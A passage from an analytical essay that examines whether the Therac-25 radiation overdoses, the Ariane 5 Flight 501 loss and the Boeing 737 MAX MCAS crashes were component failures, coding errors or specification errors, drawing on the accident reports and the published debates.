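AECL could not reproduce the malfunction, but its engineers suspected that the computer had received faulty signals about the turntable's position. The computer relied on three microswitches to locate the turntable, and a single broken connection could make their signal ambiguous. A plunger that locked the turntable could also extend while the turntable was far out of position, giving the computer another false indication. The engineers deliberately wired these conditions into a machine, found weaknesses and corrected them. Yet in its final report to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), AECL admitted that it "cannot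 be firm on the exact cause of the accident".

Leveson and Turner think a software error more likely caused the Hamilton accident, because the machine's behaviour and the injury resembled those at Yakima. Ed Miller of the FDA also suspected that the two accidents were the same. AECL modified the Yakima machine in September 1985, after the Hamilton accident, but it still overdosed a patient that December and another in 1987, which supports their view. The switch theory could still be right about Hamilton, though.

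A broken microswitch may have caused the Hamilton overdose, which would make it an ordinary component failure accident. Class3 may instead have rolled over to zero, in which case every physical part may have worked. Both the claim that no component failed in the Therac-25 accidents and the claim that coding errors caused all six assume that we know what happened at Hamilton, at Marietta and in the first overdose at Yakima. The machine's records could not show the cause, because it had too little memory to keep a proper record of its own operation. Leveson and Turner point out that without such a record, people can always attribute a software error to a passing hardware fault.

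Even at Tyler, one physical part, the audio monitor, had stopped working. It did not contribute to the first burst of radiation, but if it had worked, the operator might have heard the patient before she triggered the second. People who discuss whether a component failed at Tyler usually mean the software and ignore the monitor.

### A safety analysis without software errors

AECL had looked for dangerous failures before the accidents. In March 1983 its analysts drew up a fault tree, a diagram that starts from a dangerous event and works back to the combinations of failures that could produce it. They made three assumptions about the computer:

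1. Extensive testing had reduced programming errors, and the analysis would not include any that remained.
2. Software does not degrade through wear, fatigue or copying.
3. When a computer executes a program wrongly, the cause is faulty hardware or a random disturbance, such as an alpha particle or electromagnetic noise.

The fault tree did contain a box for "Computer selects wrong energy", with a probability of 10⁻¹¹, or one in a hundred billion, and another for the computer selecting the wrong mode, with a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹. The analysts justified neither number. Leveson and Turner infer from the assumptions that both covered only hardware failures.

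The assumption about wear is true, but it rules out only random failures. The analysts treated it as though it left nothing else to worry about, so their analysis left out the software, which had nearly full responsibility for safety. They relied on testing to catch systematic failures, and the testing was weak. AECL's quality assurance manager told a meeting of users that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours, then explained under questioning that he meant "2,700 hours of use". Better tests might not have found the defects either. Miller thought testing was unlikely to uncover every error that depends on an operator acting within a very narrow window of time.

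Numbers of this kind later misled hospital staff. After changing the switches at Hamilton, AECL claimed that the machine was safer by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. Leveson guesses that the company took the typical probability of a microswitch failure, 10⁻⁵, and multiplied it by the probabilities for the other interlocks. That calculation is valid only if the failures are independent, and it leaves out software. If the switch did not cause the overdose, the repair may have left the real cause just as likely to recur. The physicist at Yakima later wrote that, given such an improvement, the staff did not believe that the accelerator could have malfunctioned.

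When AECL included software errors in a later analysis, it gave them all the same generic failure rate. Leveson and Turner compare this to assigning a single failure rate to everything that can go wrong with a car.

### Did the program fail?

In the Tyler accidents and the second Yakima accident, probably no physical part failed apart from the audio monitor. The ion chambers worked as built, but they gave badly wrong readings because they were not designed to measure a beam that strong.

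The question about the written specification is harder to answer, because there was hardly any. After Tyler, the FDA asked AECL for its software documents, and a reviewer noted in October 1986 "an apparent lack of documentation on software specifications". In July 1987, AECL's representative told users that software documentation was a lower priority and that the FDA would not receive any for more than a year.

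Leveson's definition of failure counts assumed requirements as well as written ones. If only written requirements counted, the Therac-25's software could hardly have failed, whatever it did to the patients. It would also follow, absurdly, that any company could make its programs incapable of failure by writing nothing down. The factory case was hard because the owner and the programmer assumed different things. The Therac-25 is an easier case because the people who built it left evidence of what they assumed.

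Some of that evidence is in the code. The program contained an instruction to stop setting the magnets if the mode or energy changed, so the programmer knew that an operator might make an edit during those eight seconds and meant the program to respond. But the instruction had no effect after the first magnet. Class3 existed to make the program check the turntable, and no one would write such a check intending the program to skip it on every 256th pass.

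AECL's fault tree, though not a specification, is also evidence that the computer was meant to select the right energy and mode. Two years before the first overdose, it listed the computer selecting the wrong energy or the wrong mode among the events to avoid, so this purpose predates the accidents. At Tyler, the computer fired a beam with the settings for the wrong mode.

So the software failed in these three accidents, both by Leveson's definition with assumed requirements and by that of Avižienis and colleagues, who judge a system by its intended function. Under IEC 61508, the failures would be systematic. "Coding error" is a fair name for both defects, since each program departed from what its programmer meant it to do.

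The programmer already had the right idea about edits and turntable checks but carried it out badly. Someone could object that the real flaw was a missing requirement, because nobody had specified that an edit must take effect even if it comes within eight seconds. Witchel's *Therac-25*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas, draws a similar lesson: "If you want safety properties, specify them, at least informally." AECL should have had a written rule that the beam and the turntable must agree before the beam comes on, which would have given testers something to test. The missing rule explains why nobody caught the mistakes, but it does not make them correct behaviour.

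Leveson and Turner accept the label "coding error", calling the Therac-25 accidents "fairly unique in having software coding errors involved". By Leveson's own account, the Therac-25 is an exception to her general rule about software accidents. Readers can easily miss this because she often states the rule while discussing the machine. Her thirty-year retrospective, *The Therac-25* (Leveson, 2017), repeats the rule without mentioning there that these accidents were an exception.

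In the same article she criticises the widespread belief that software does not fail, and a few paragraphs later writes that, although hardware may fail, "the design itself doesn't fail". The remarks are compatible if the second means only that a design does not wear out, which AECL's analysts had also assumed in 1983.

### The bug and the design

Saltzer (1996), in a teaching guide for an MIT class, predicts that asking students "what really went wrong here?" may be enough to generate half a dozen positions. Leveson and Turner think the software's design was unsafe as a whole, and that this mattered more than the particular mistake in the code. In their view, almost any complex program will behave unexpectedly under some conditions, and engineers who fix one bug should expect another. The basic mistakes were poor software engineering and building a machine that depended on its software for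 safety.

The best evidence for this comes from the Therac-20, an earlier machine that AECL developed with the French company CGR. It could also produce either electrons or X-rays, and its software had the same defect that caused the Tyler accidents. After hearing about Tyler, Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago's radiation therapy centre, looked for the problem on the Therac-20 that the centre used to teach students. Whenever a new class started, the machine blew fuses and tripped breakers, sometimes three times a week, and then the trouble disappeared for months. Borger found that new students edited the settings in unusual ways, and that certain sequences of edits triggered the bug and blew the fuses.

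No Therac-20 patient suffered an overdose, because separate circuits monitored how the beam was spread and stopped it from turning on. CGR and AECL had built the machine around older equipment that could work without a computer, and had kept its interlocks. In the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, the program's failure did not become a failure of the whole machine. The two machines had the same defect and their operators made the same kind of keyboard mistake, but the hardware differed in one important way, so the comparison comes close to an experiment.

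The events between Tyler and the second Yakima accident support the same conclusion. Correcting the missed edit would not have fixed Class3, which nobody knew was faulty. But an AECL manager said that the full set of hardware and software changes the company had planned after Tyler and not yet installed would have prevented the Yakima overdose. These changes included a circuit that would shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, whatever the software did. By February 1987, the FDA had also found at least two more software features that could expose patients to unintended radiation.

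The bug and the missing interlock were both necessary for the two deaths at Tyler, since without the bug the men would have received their normal treatment. The evidence therefore doesn't show that the bug mattered less. The interlock does matter more to someone deciding what to change, because it protects against errors that nobody has found yet. Borger's discovery concerns only the missed edit. Leveson later wrote that the Therac-20's hardware had made the same "flaws" (plural) harmless, but Leveson and Turner do not report anyone finding the Class3 counter on that machine.

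The bug is also hard to separate from the design at Yakima. Class3, the one-byte variable that overflowed, was part of the software that AECL used instead of hardware interlocks. The overflow killed a patient because the designers had made that byte part of the only barrier between him and the beam. In a routine that formatted printouts, the same error might only have spoiled a page. At Tyler, the unsafe design included letting tasks share variables without properly coordinating access, which a programmer would call a coding practice.

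Another reason not to dismiss particular bugs is that tracing one early may prevent later harm. The interlocks on the Therac-20 protected patients so well that the defect looked like an electrical nuisance. Fuses at Chicago had been blowing since the centre acquired the machine, but nobody traced the problem to the software until after the deaths in Texas. If someone had, AECL might have learned about the missed edit before it harmed a patient at Tyler.

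## Ariane 5 and the notion of a specification error

The Therac-25's programmer meant the software to notice a late edit but wrote code that missed it. The engineers behind Ariane 5's guidance software, by contrast, knew that a particular calculation could go wrong and decided together that they didn't need to protect it. Nothing in their requirements called for protection. The accident, on Flight 501, therefore looks like a clear case of a specification error, though people who studied it closely have given it several other names. In a specification error, a requirement is wrong or missing, so a part can meet its requirements and still cause harm.

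They did not dispute the facts, which are far better established than those of the Therac-25. Investigators read the memories of both guidance units, which searchers had found in the debris. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board also examined the code and considered the chain of events established beyond reasonable doubt.

### Forty seconds of flight

Ariane 5 carried two inertial reference units. Each contained laser gyroscopes, accelerometers and a computer that used them to work out the rocket's attitude and velocity. One unit was active, and the other ran alongside it as a back-up. The main on-board computer used the active unit's data to steer the rocket, swivelling the nozzles of the two solid boosters and the main engine. If it detected that the active unit had failed, it switched to the back-up.

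The units were practically the same as those on Ariane 4, especially in their software. According to the journalist Tim Furniss, the French company Sextant Avionique made them, and they had flown on 57 successful Ariane 4 launches.

Before launch, a unit has to align itself by finding the vertical from gravity and north from the Earth's rotation. The calculation assumes that the rocket is standing still on the pad. Once the rocket moves, the calculation treats the movement as sensor error, and its results are meaningless. It kept running for about 40 seconds of flight on both rockets.

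Alignment kept running after ignition for a reason that went back more than ten years, to earlier Ariane models. Normal alignment takes 45 minutes or more, and engineers wanted to be able to halt a countdown in its last seconds and resume without repeating it. On Ariane 4, the units entered flight mode nine seconds before ignition. Alignment continued for 50 seconds from that point because the ground equipment needed time to take back control after a halt. Launch crews used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch preparation and did not need it, but the programme kept it for what the board called "commonality reasons", presumably because nobody wanted to change software that worked.

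| Seconds after the command to ignite the main engine | Event |
|---|---|
| −3 | The units enter flight mode, and the 50-second alignment period begins |
| About 7 | Lift-off |
| 36.7 | The back-up unit stops |
| About 0.05 seconds later | The active unit stops |
| 39 | The rocket breaks up and destroys itself |
| 47 | The alignment function would have switched off |

The alignment calculation produced a number called the horizontal bias, which indicates how precise the alignment is and depends on the horizontal velocity that the unit senses. The program calculated it as a 64-bit floating-point number and then converted it to a signed 16-bit integer, the format that caused the flood in the imaginary factory example. On Ariane 4, the value could not reach the limit of that format during the alignment period. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the value reached the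 limit about 30 seconds after lift-off.

Unlike the factory's controller, which stored a nonsensical number and carried on, the computer in the inertial unit detected that the number did not fit and raised an exception, a signal that a program has met a condition it cannot process normally. The code did not handle exceptions at that point, so the unit followed a general rule in the system specification. The rule required it, after any exception, to report the failure on the databus that connected the computers, save the details in permanent memory and shut down its processor.

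The back-up unit had shut down a moment earlier for the same reason, so the on-board computer could not switch to it. The computer read the active unit's diagnostic message as flight data and swung the nozzles to their limits to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from the oncoming air, and the aerodynamic forces tore the boosters from the main stage. The separation triggered the self-destruct system, as designed.

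Furniss reported that the rocket's payload, four Cluster science satellites, was lost with it. Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, put the cost at about 1.9 billion French francs, then some 370 million dollars, and the delay at a year.

### Seven conversions at risk

The engineers had analysed every operation that might raise an exception and found seven variables whose conversion could overflow. Protecting a conversion takes processor time, and the project had set a maximum workload of 80 per cent for the unit's computer. The engineers protected four of the variables and left three unprotected, including the horizontal bias, because they reasoned that each was either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. Project partners at several contractual levels agreed to this decision.

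The designers were right about Ariane 4, but they seem not to have checked their assumption properly. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables. When the designers made the decision, they had not fully understood what values the horizontal bias might take if the alignment function kept running after lift-off.

The partners also agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory, which made the old software dangerous, out of the requirements and specification that the unit's supplier worked from. The board regarded this as even more important than the decision about the variables.

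The omission also explains why no test caught the problem. The supplier tested whether the unit could withstand harsher environmental conditions than it expected on Ariane 5, but nobody tested whether the unit would work through an Ariane 5 countdown and flight. The board thought such a test was feasible. Engineers could have fed simulated accelerometer signals into a unit while a turntable imitated the rocket's rotation, which would have exposed the error.

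Ground simulations of complete flights gave the project another opportunity to find the error. These used much of the real equipment, but software modules stood in for the inertial units. The project had originally planned to connect the actual units but dropped the plan in 1992. The board accepted that the reasons were technically valid but thought it risky to assume that the units' own tests, or their service on Ariane 4, had shown that they would work in the new rocket. After the accident, engineers ran the unit's software with the trajectory of Flight 501, and it stopped just as it had in the air.

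### Why the spare unit did not help

The order to shut down makes sense if hardware breaks at random. A processor that produces an impossible number is then probably faulty, and its twin is probably fine, so the safest thing is to shut the faulty one down before it sends out bad data.

Like the factory's duplicate controllers, though, the two units shared a program and its defect. Under the shutdown rule, a meaningless result from an unnecessary function therefore switched off both units, and the rocket lost all guidance. The units could not restart, because a restarted computer could not easily work out the rocket's attitude in mid-flight. The board wrote that the shutdown "finally proved fatal" and that the exception had switched off two "still healthy" units, which in its view could have kept sending their best estimates of the attitude.

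Le Lann, a researcher at the French computing institute INRIA, agreed with Avižienis and colleagues that redundant copies should differ, unless designers first prove that no flaw in the requirements or the design can make identical ones all fail together. Without that proof, he argued, adding more copies does not help, and a third inertial unit would not have saved Flight 501. He accused the board of overlooking this because it had described the rocket's redundancy as "considerable". That is a little unfair, since the board did warn that both units ran the same software.

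Different software in the two inertial reference computers might have saved the rocket. A second team of programmers might, for example, have chosen a larger number format. But if that team had worked from the same specification, it would also have had no Ariane 5 trajectory data, and it would have had the same instruction to shut down after any exception. Programs written separately can still share mistakes that come from their requirements.

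### A reuse error

The board attributed the loss of guidance to "specification and design errors in the software", but it also wrote that the supplier was "only following the specification" in making the processor stop. Both statements can be true, but if the specification was wrong, it is odd to place the error in the software. *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's press release about the findings, quotes the board's verdict and then attributes the failure to detect the fault to "shortcomings in the system approach concerning the software", a phrase open to different interpretations.

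Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, attributed the Ariane 5 failure to a "reuse specification error". The project had reused a module that worked only for a limited range of inputs, and the code did not state the limit. Jézéquel and Meyer reached this diagnosis after ruling out other causes. They saw no management failure, because the project had careful procedures, and they did not blame the programming language, Ada, because it offered a way to catch the exception. They ruled out the design and the implementation because the analysis of the variables was correct for Ariane 4, and engineers who have proved that something cannot happen need not check for it. They ruled out testing because nobody can test everything.

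Jézéquel and Meyer recommended Design by Contract, in which each module states the conditions its callers must meet. The module that converts the horizontal bias, for example, would state that the bias must not exceed a given maximum. They thought this would "probably" have prevented the crash, since any competent review team would have checked whether Ariane 5 met the condition. Meyer had designed a programming language, Eiffel, that supports such contracts directly.

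The argument by elimination fails because it assumes a proof, and the board found no sign that anyone had proved anything about the horizontal bias. The design therefore can't be ruled out so easily as a source of the failure.

Ken Garlington, a Lockheed Martin engineer who had worked on flight control software for the F-16 and F-22 fighters, criticized the remedy in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"* (Garlington, 1997). He pointed out that the condition printed in the article would not have worked. It applied to a number that was already an integer, but the error occurred while the program was converting a floating-point number to an integer. The condition also set no lower limit, although a large negative number would overflow too.

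That mistake is easy to correct. A more serious difficulty is that reviewers could have judged the condition only by comparing it with Ariane 5's trajectory, which the partners had left out of the unit's specification. The supplier's reviewers did not have the trajectory data. The prime contractor's reviewers might have had it, but their company had helped decide to omit it. Garlington argued that a proper integrated test would have exposed the problem without any change to the code or the programming language.

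Jézéquel replied that he and Meyer had not claimed so much. He wrote that contracts were neither sufficient nor necessary, but that engineers did need to check a component's specification before reusing it somewhere new. He published his reply on a web page with comments by others, including Dewar, a well-known advocate of Ada. Dewar thought that a systematic code review, or almost any extra care in this area, would also have prevented the crash. He was unconvinced by claims that someone's favourite language would have averted a particular disaster.

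This weaker diagnosis is hard to dispute, since everyone agrees that nobody properly checked the old unit against the new rocket. But the word "reuse" only identifies when the mistake became dangerous. The mistake itself could still lie in the requirements, the design or the testing.

### A requirements error

Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld, argued that Jézéquel and Meyer should have concluded that the requirements were wrong (Ladkin 1998). He divided a system roughly into requirements, design (including the code) and hardware. Nobody blamed the hardware, and Jézéquel and Meyer had ruled out the design, which left only the requirements. Instead they proposed annotating the code, which is a change to the design.

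Ladkin reconstructed the requirements error from Garlington's criticism. The programmers wrote the software to Ariane 4's requirements, which kept the horizontal bias within a certain range. The software still depended on that range when it was reused on Ariane 5, but nobody wrote the range into the new requirements. It conflicted with the trajectory described in other Ariane 5 requirements. This is a specification error in a strong sense, because someone could have found the contradiction by comparing the old limit with the new trajectory, without running a program.

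Ladkin still put part of the blame on the language. He would have preferred one that forced programmers to write "no handler" wherever they chose not to handle a possible exception, so that safety examiners would see the choice, though he admitted that they might still skim over it. The partners would have learned nothing new from this, since they had made the choice themselves, but it might have helped outsiders. The board found no justification in the source code for the decision, and thought that the amount of documentation had hidden it from external reviewers. But an outsider who noticed the missing handler would still have had to ask for the trajectory.

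### Not a software error at all

Le Lann denied that the software engineers had made any error that contributed to the loss. The memory that the horizontal bias needs depends on how fast the rocket moves sideways. He thought the engineers responsible for the whole system should have worked out the range of values from the physics and put it in the specification. The programmers were not given the range, and they wrote a conversion procedure that was correct in itself.

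Le Lann supported this by imagining that the engineers had built the conversion into a chip, still with a 16-bit result. Flight 501 would have ended the same way, and the board would have called the cause a hardware design error. He thought this label would be just as meaningless.

The thought experiment shows that it made no difference whether the conversion ran in software. It doesn't rule out a design error, because a chip with too little room for its results is badly designed, whoever chose the size. Nor did the programmers simply lack information, since the people who analysed the seven variables had asked the right question about the horizontal bias and answered it wrongly. Le Lann is more convincing about who was responsible. Partners at several levels had approved the answer, so it is misleading to call it a programmers' mistake.

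Le Lann's later article, *The Failure of the Satellite launcher Ariane 4.5*, reduced the accident to a single cause, which was that nobody had specified that alignment should stop at lift-off on Ariane 5. If the alignment function had not been running, the overflow could not have happened. The function no longer ran after lift-off on the next two flights, 502 and 503, so any repairs to its code made no difference in flight. Le Lann joked that Flight 501 was the only launch of a fictitious "Ariane 4.5", a rocket with Ariane 5's technology that needed alignment after lift-off.

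*The Ariane 5 Failure*, by Ladkin's research group, calls this argument compelling and says that a graph of the accident's causes supports it. But the argument shows only that stopping the alignment function would have been enough to prevent the accident. The specification separately required the unit to shut down after an exception in any function, including those that Ariane 5 needed. Without this requirement, the overflow would probably have been harmless. The accident therefore needed at least two separate mistakes in the requirements, and Le Lann himself had listed ten faults in his 1996 paper.

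Seven years after his first analysis, Ladkin read a paper by Colin O'Halloran, a member of the board, and moved closer to Le Lann's view. *Ariane notes* (Ladkin, 2005) explains that the calculation that overflowed was probably left over from an older inertial system with mechanical gyroscopes. When engineers built a new system with laser gyroscopes for Ariane 4, they rewrote the software in Ada and kept the calculation, although it no longer made much sense. If the board's guess about this is right, even Ariane 4 did not need the calculation.

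Ladkin concluded that the case was not software reuse, because the new program contained none of the old code. O'Halloran had written of a subtler "re-use" of old requirements. Ladkin's conclusion seems right about the change of gyroscopes but not about the step from Ariane 4 to Ariane 5. The board found that the software was practically the same on both rockets, so Jézéquel and Meyer's description still holds.

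O'Halloran's paper also casts doubt on Le Lann's view that it was "natural and obvious" to Ariane 5 engineers that alignment should stop at lift-off. According to O'Halloran, it is unclear whether they could have known this when they wrote the unit's requirements, because later design decisions may have made the feature useless. If so, the requirement was reasonable at first, and the mistake was not removing it later.

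### Everyone's own field

Nuseibeh (1997), in the magazine column *Ariane 5*, took much the same view of the decision to leave the variables unprotected. He thought it was correct when the engineers made it but became wrong when the requirements changed. He called this a failure of risk management, because nobody reviewed the risky decision as the project evolved.

Most of the column collects explanations that Nuseibeh, then a lecturer at Imperial College London, had heard from others. Programmers blamed the unprotected conversion, and designers blamed a system that could cope only with random hardware failures. Requirements engineers complained that the alignment function served no requirement after lift-off, test engineers blamed the missing trajectory test, and project managers blamed weak reviews. Each group was sure that better work at its own stage would have prevented the accident,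 and Nuseibeh thought every group was right.

Nuseibeh's colleague Jeff Kramer pointed out that the many people eager to claim the mistake for their own profession were all researchers, and that practitioners were "much less enthusiastic about accepting blame". A researcher benefits when an expensive disaster is attributed to a problem his field studies. Meyer had a language to recommend, and Le Lann had a method for proving system designs correct. Even Nuseibeh, whose research was partly on requirements, blamed changing requirements.

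This doesn't refute their arguments, but it helps to explain why they presented compatible claims as rivals. The accident required the unprotected conversion, the useless alignment, the shutdown rule and the missing trajectory test, so removing any one of them would probably have saved the rocket. But "coding error" is still the least accurate label, because the code did what its programmers had decided it should do.

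### The three questions

No physical part appears to have stopped working as built until aerodynamic forces tore the rocket apart. Starting 22 seconds after the ignition command, the hydraulic pressure in the main engine's nozzle controls varied about ten times a second. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board could not fully explain these variations, but judged that they had nothing to do with the loss.

The inertial units probably met their written specification. They continued the alignment for as long as their requirements demanded, and after the exception they reported and recorded the failure and shut down as specified. Their specification did not include the flight path that made the conversion overflow. Jézéquel and Meyer said that an obscure document limited the horizontal bias to 16 bits, though Garlington doubted that the board's wording supported this. If Jézéquel and Meyer were right, the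 people who put the unit on a faster rocket ignored the limit, but the unit still met its specification.

It is harder to tell whether the on-board computer departed from its specification. The computer mistook a diagnostic message for flight data, but the board did not explain what the specification required when such a message arrived. As Le Lann conceded, interpreting the message correctly would not have saved the flight, because both inertial reference units had already stopped.

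The inertial units were meant to supply attitude and velocity throughout the flight, but they stopped after 30 seconds. It is less obvious whether the conversion routine failed to do what it was meant to do, because nobody needed it to do anything after lift-off on Ariane 5.

The units failed by the definition of Avižienis and colleagues, and the causes included faults in the specification. Leveson stressed that both units shut down as their designers intended, but whether they failed by her definition depends, as with the Therac-25, on whether assumed requirements count. If only written requirements count, the units did not fail, and Flight 501 was a component interaction accident. But the Therac-25's software failed only because assumed requirements did count, and there is similar evidence of what Ariane's engineers assumed. They left the horizontal bias unprotected because they believed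 it would never overflow, so they clearly meant the unit to work without an overflow. The units therefore failed too if they are judged in the same way as the Therac-25.

The two accidents still differ, because AECL's code failed to carry out a sound idea, while the Ariane 5 code carried out a decision that the engineers had based on a false belief about the rocket. "Specification error" is a good name for the Ariane mistake if it covers the outdated alignment requirement and the shutdown rule as well as the missing trajectory. But a specification error does not rule out a component failure. Claiming that no component failed means setting aside what everyone involved expected of the units. That is easier to defend for Ariane 5 than for the Therac-25, because the Ariane partners had at least written down their requirements.

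## MCAS and the notion of a single point of failure

Ariane 5's back-up unit could not help because it ran the same program as the main one. The Boeing 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side, but on both fatal flights MCAS relied on false readings from the left one without comparing them with the right. Engineers call this a single point of failure, meaning that the failure of one component is enough to cause the dangerous outcome. Applying the term to these crashes implies that a component failed, yet safety engineers also cite them as accidents in which the software met its requirements.

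### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, and Boeing had to mount them further forward. In testing, the aircraft tended to pitch up when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was already high. This broke a US rule about how the force on the pilot's controls should change in a manoeuvre. Boeing made some aerodynamic changes and added MCAS, which pushed the nose back down by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots also turn the stabiliser themselves, which is called trimming, to hold a steady climb or descent without constant effort. For quick movements they pull or push the control column, which moves the elevators, hinged surfaces at the stabiliser's rear edge.

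The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how MCAS worked. When a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps fully up, and the angle of attack from one sensor passed a threshold that varied with speed, MCAS turned the stabiliser to push the nose down. The pilots could stop or reverse this with the trim switches on their control wheels, but if the reading was still above the threshold five seconds after they let go, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

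The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) later listed this repetition among the aircraft's safety problems. Each command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount from its current position, so repeated commands added up (FAA, 2020). If pilots only partly corrected each movement, the elevator would eventually be unable to counteract the stabiliser.

Pilots could also shut off the stabiliser's electric motor with two cutout switches and turn a wheel by hand. But they did not know about MCAS. According to *Boeing 737 MAX Safe to Fly?* (Hampton and Daniels, 2021), an article for a British club of safety engineers, Boeing had argued that an automatic system need not appear in the crew's operating manual, and the FAA eventually agreed.

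### Lion Air 610

The Lion Air aircraft received a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor on its left side after trouble with an earlier one. The repair shop had most likely miscalibrated the replacement, which read about 21 degrees too high.

On the flight before the accident, the captain's stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn that the wings are about to lose lift, went off at take-off and never stopped. Once the flaps were up, MCAS began pushing the nose down. After this had happened several times, the captain noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself and used the cutout switches to turn off the trim motor. When he turned the motor back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he turned it off again and trimmed with the hand wheel for the rest of the flight. After landing, he told an engineer about disagreements between the airspeed and altitude readings and a warning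 about the system that gives the controls their feel, but the next crew took off with the same false readings.

On flight 610, on 29 October 2018, the first officer worked on the checklist for unreliable airspeed but never finished it, while the captain countered MCAS with his trim switches. The crew extended the flaps again for almost two minutes, which prevented MCAS from acting, and then retracted them. Over the next six minutes, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The captain handed the controls to the first officer. The last few corrections were too small, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board.

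### Ethiopian 302

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to have their crews use the cutout switches if something similar happened. An Ethiopian Airlines crew did so on 10 March 2019 and still crashed. EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) gives the sequence almost second by second.

Both sensors gave normal readings on the runway. Shortly after lift-off the left one jumped to 74.5 degrees, while the right one never went above 15.3. The 59-degree gap between them narrowed to about 49 degrees near the end of the flight. The captain tried three times to engage the autopilot, which stayed on for 32 seconds.

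With the autopilot off and the flaps up, MCAS ran for nine seconds and moved the stabiliser from 4.6 units to 2.1, on a scale where 4 is neutral and 0 is fully nose-down. The captain was pulling on the column with about 90 pounds (40 kilograms) of force. He trimmed back only to 2.3 units before MCAS activated again. He interrupted the second activation, and the first officer suggested the cutout switches. When MCAS gave a third command, the stabiliser did not move.

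The stabiliser was still at 2.3 units, and the engines were still close to take-off power. The aircraft passed its speed limit of 340 knots. At such speeds the air presses so hard on the stabiliser that nobody can turn it by hand, and when the first officer tried the trim wheel, he said it was not working. The nose rose when both pilots pulled and sank when only one did. After about two and a half minutes, the flight recorder logged two short electric trim inputs, so one of the pilots must have turned the motor back on. Five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser to 1 unit. The aircraft dived into a field at about 500 knots, and all 157 people on board died.

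The French investigators, the BEA, thought the Ethiopian report said too little about the crew. According to FlightGlobal, they called coordination between the two pilots "very limited and insufficient" and criticized the crew for not reducing thrust. The pilots probably did make mistakes, but Hampton and Daniels describe a simulator session in which an American crew who knew what was coming faced the same situation and recovered only with a technique that is not in the MAX flight manual.

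### Why the Ethiopian sensor went wrong

Nobody disputes that the Ethiopian sensor gave false readings, but the investigators disagree about why. The EAIB concluded that electrical problems present since the aircraft's production made the sensor's heater fail, causing the false readings.

The NTSB agreed with the Ethiopians about the role of MCAS but said the evidence did not support the electrical explanation. It concluded that an object, most likely a bird, had struck and broken off the sensor's vane, the small fin that swings with the airflow. The French BEA's *Safety Investigation into the Accident to the Boeing 737 Registered ET-AVJ* (2023) also refers to the vane's "rupture".

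The Ethiopians objected that there was no physical trace of a collision, such as a dead bird near the flight path. According to the news report *U.S. safety experts dispute Ethiopia 737 MAX crash findings*, the NTSB replied that the two sides had made only a partial search, a week after the crash, and had never recovered the sensor. The lack of a dead bird is therefore weak evidence against a collision.

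The flight recorder data don't settle the matter either. About four seconds after the two sensors began to disagree, an anti-ice warning lit up, and the pilots later traced it to the "left alpha vane", another name for the left sensor. The sensor's heating had evidently stopped. That is consistent with the Ethiopian explanation, but also with a bird strike, because a vane that breaks off takes its heater with it. The recorded angle jumped to 74.5 degrees in three-quarters of a second, which looks more like a part breaking off than a heater going cold. The American and French explanation therefore seems more likely, though nobody can be certain without the sensor.

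The sensor failure would be random if a bird strike caused it, since that is chance damage, and systematic if the cause was an electrical defect from the factory. Both sides agree that the sensor failed. The Ethiopian transport minister also said so when the report came out, according to the Ethiopian News Agency (ENA, 2022), and her ministry blamed the crash on "a faulty safety feature", meaning MCAS.

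### A "major" hazard

Before a new airliner can enter service, its maker has to work out how each system might go wrong and how bad the result would be. Hazards are classed as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. Boeing classified an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major, meaning that it might reduce the pilots' control or the aircraft's redundancy, or give the crew more work.

A failure's class determines how rare it must be. A major failure may occur at most once in 100,000 flight hours (10⁻⁵ per hour), and Hampton and Daniels say a single device can usually meet this limit. The conventional limit for a catastrophic failure, one that would probably destroy the aircraft, is once in a billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). Designers must also assume that any single part may fail on any flight, however unlikely, and show that the aircraft would survive.

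If each aircraft in a fleet of 1,000 flies 3,000 hours a year, the fleet flies three million hours a year. The limit for major failures allows 30 a year across the fleet. The limit for catastrophic failures allows 0.003 a year, or one in about 330 years.

No one could expect a vane on the outside of an aircraft to go wrong only once in a billion hours. Two vanes can be much more reliable if the computer compares them. If each goes wrong once in 100,000 hours, and for unrelated reasons, both will go wrong in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. Boeing's hazard classification therefore largely decided whether MCAS needed the second sensor. If Boeing had classified the hazard as catastrophic, it could not have relied on one sensor.

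The hazard class also determined how thoroughly engineers had to check the design. A major hazard required software developed to Development Assurance Level C, a middle level. According to Hampton and Daniels, this level did not require a detailed analysis of what happens when individual components fail. So nobody considered how a false sensor reading would affect the other systems that used it or tested repeated MCAS activations.

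Boeing had first assessed a weaker version of MCAS, which worked at high speed and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing tried this movement in a simulator, where it caused no serious handling problems. Later tests showed that the aircraft also needed help at low speed, and Boeing raised the limit there to 2.5 degrees, about four times as much. At the 0.27 degrees a second recorded on the Ethiopian flight, the original movement would have lasted about two seconds and the new one about nine. On that flight, a second full movement after the captain's small correction would have driven the stabiliser to its nose-down stop.

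Accounts differ on whether anyone reassessed the hazard after this change. Hampton and Daniels say that Boeing considered the hazards less serious at low speed and did no further simulator tests of them. Ladkin, who had also written about Ariane 5, drew on the US Congress's investigation when he commented in 2020 that Boeing had changed the conditions for activating MCAS without revisiting the hazard assessment. The NTSB, which had read parts of Boeing's safety analysis, says in a footnote that pilots re-evaluated the hazard in a motion simulator after the change of March 2016 and kept it in the same class. The NTSB's version is more specific and may well be right, but the assessment was still inadequate because Boeing never simulated a false sensor reading.

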